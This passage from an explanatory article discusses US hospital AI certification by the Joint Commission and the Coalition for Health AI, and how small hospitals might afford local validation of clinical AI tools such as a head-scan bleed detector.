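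The American programme certifies the hospital instead. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, released guidance developed with the Coalition for Health AI on AI policies, local validation and monitoring, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the coalition turned this guidance into detailed playbooks in 2026 and that the Joint Commission launched its certification a week later. The certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and training and transparency. Any health care organisation can apply, even one that the Joint Commission doesn't accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare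 organizations*.

In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Patients could easily misread the certificate, which shows that a hospital has a sound process for choosing and monitoring its software. The programme does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains. A certified hospital may still be using a sepsis model that misses most cases, although it is more likely to find out.

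The guidance is also flexible. Brian Anderson, who heads the coalition, said the aim was to make responsible AI usable for health systems of all sizes and resource levels, according to HIT Consultant (2025). This flexibility makes it easier for small hospitals to take part, but it also means that two certified hospitals may have done very different amounts of testing. A buyer or patient would need to see the test results to compare them.

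### Small hospitals

Most of the work of local validation is the same whatever the hospital's size. Suppose it takes 300 hours to connect the head-scan program, run the silent trial and check the results. For a hospital that does 20,000 head scans a year, that is less than a minute per scan in the first year. For one that does 1,500, it is 12 minutes per scan, probably more time than the program will save.

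Many hospitals do not test predictive models locally. In *Health Affairs* in 2025, Nong and colleagues reported that 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have run these tests. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore depend on busier clinicians to catch errors that local testing would have found.

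Small hospitals could share the work. Ten hospitals with six bleeds a month each would collect 60 in a month, and one team could analyse all the results. But a good average could hide poor results at one hospital with an old scanner. If nine hospitals have a miss rate of 4% and the tenth has a rate of 24%, the combined rate is only 6%. Each hospital would still need to check that its scans reach the program properly, that its inputs resemble those of the other hospitals and that the program marks a similar share of its scans. These checks don't require confirmed diagnoses and would take days instead of months.

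The vendor could pay for some of this, since it gains the most from the sale and already knows how to connect the software, but it shouldn't be the only one to judge the results. A regional health authority or a university hospital could evaluate them for several small hospitals, and could also have someone on call at night with the power to turn the program off.

A small hospital that can't arrange any of this might reasonably wait until similar hospitals have published their results. But if it has no radiologist at night, some bleeds will go unseen until morning while it waits. It could then start by using the program only to add warnings. For example, a marked scan could prompt a call to an on-call radiologist elsewhere, while every unmarked scan still gets the same reading as before. Staff would have to keep to this, and the hospital could check the log to see whether they do.
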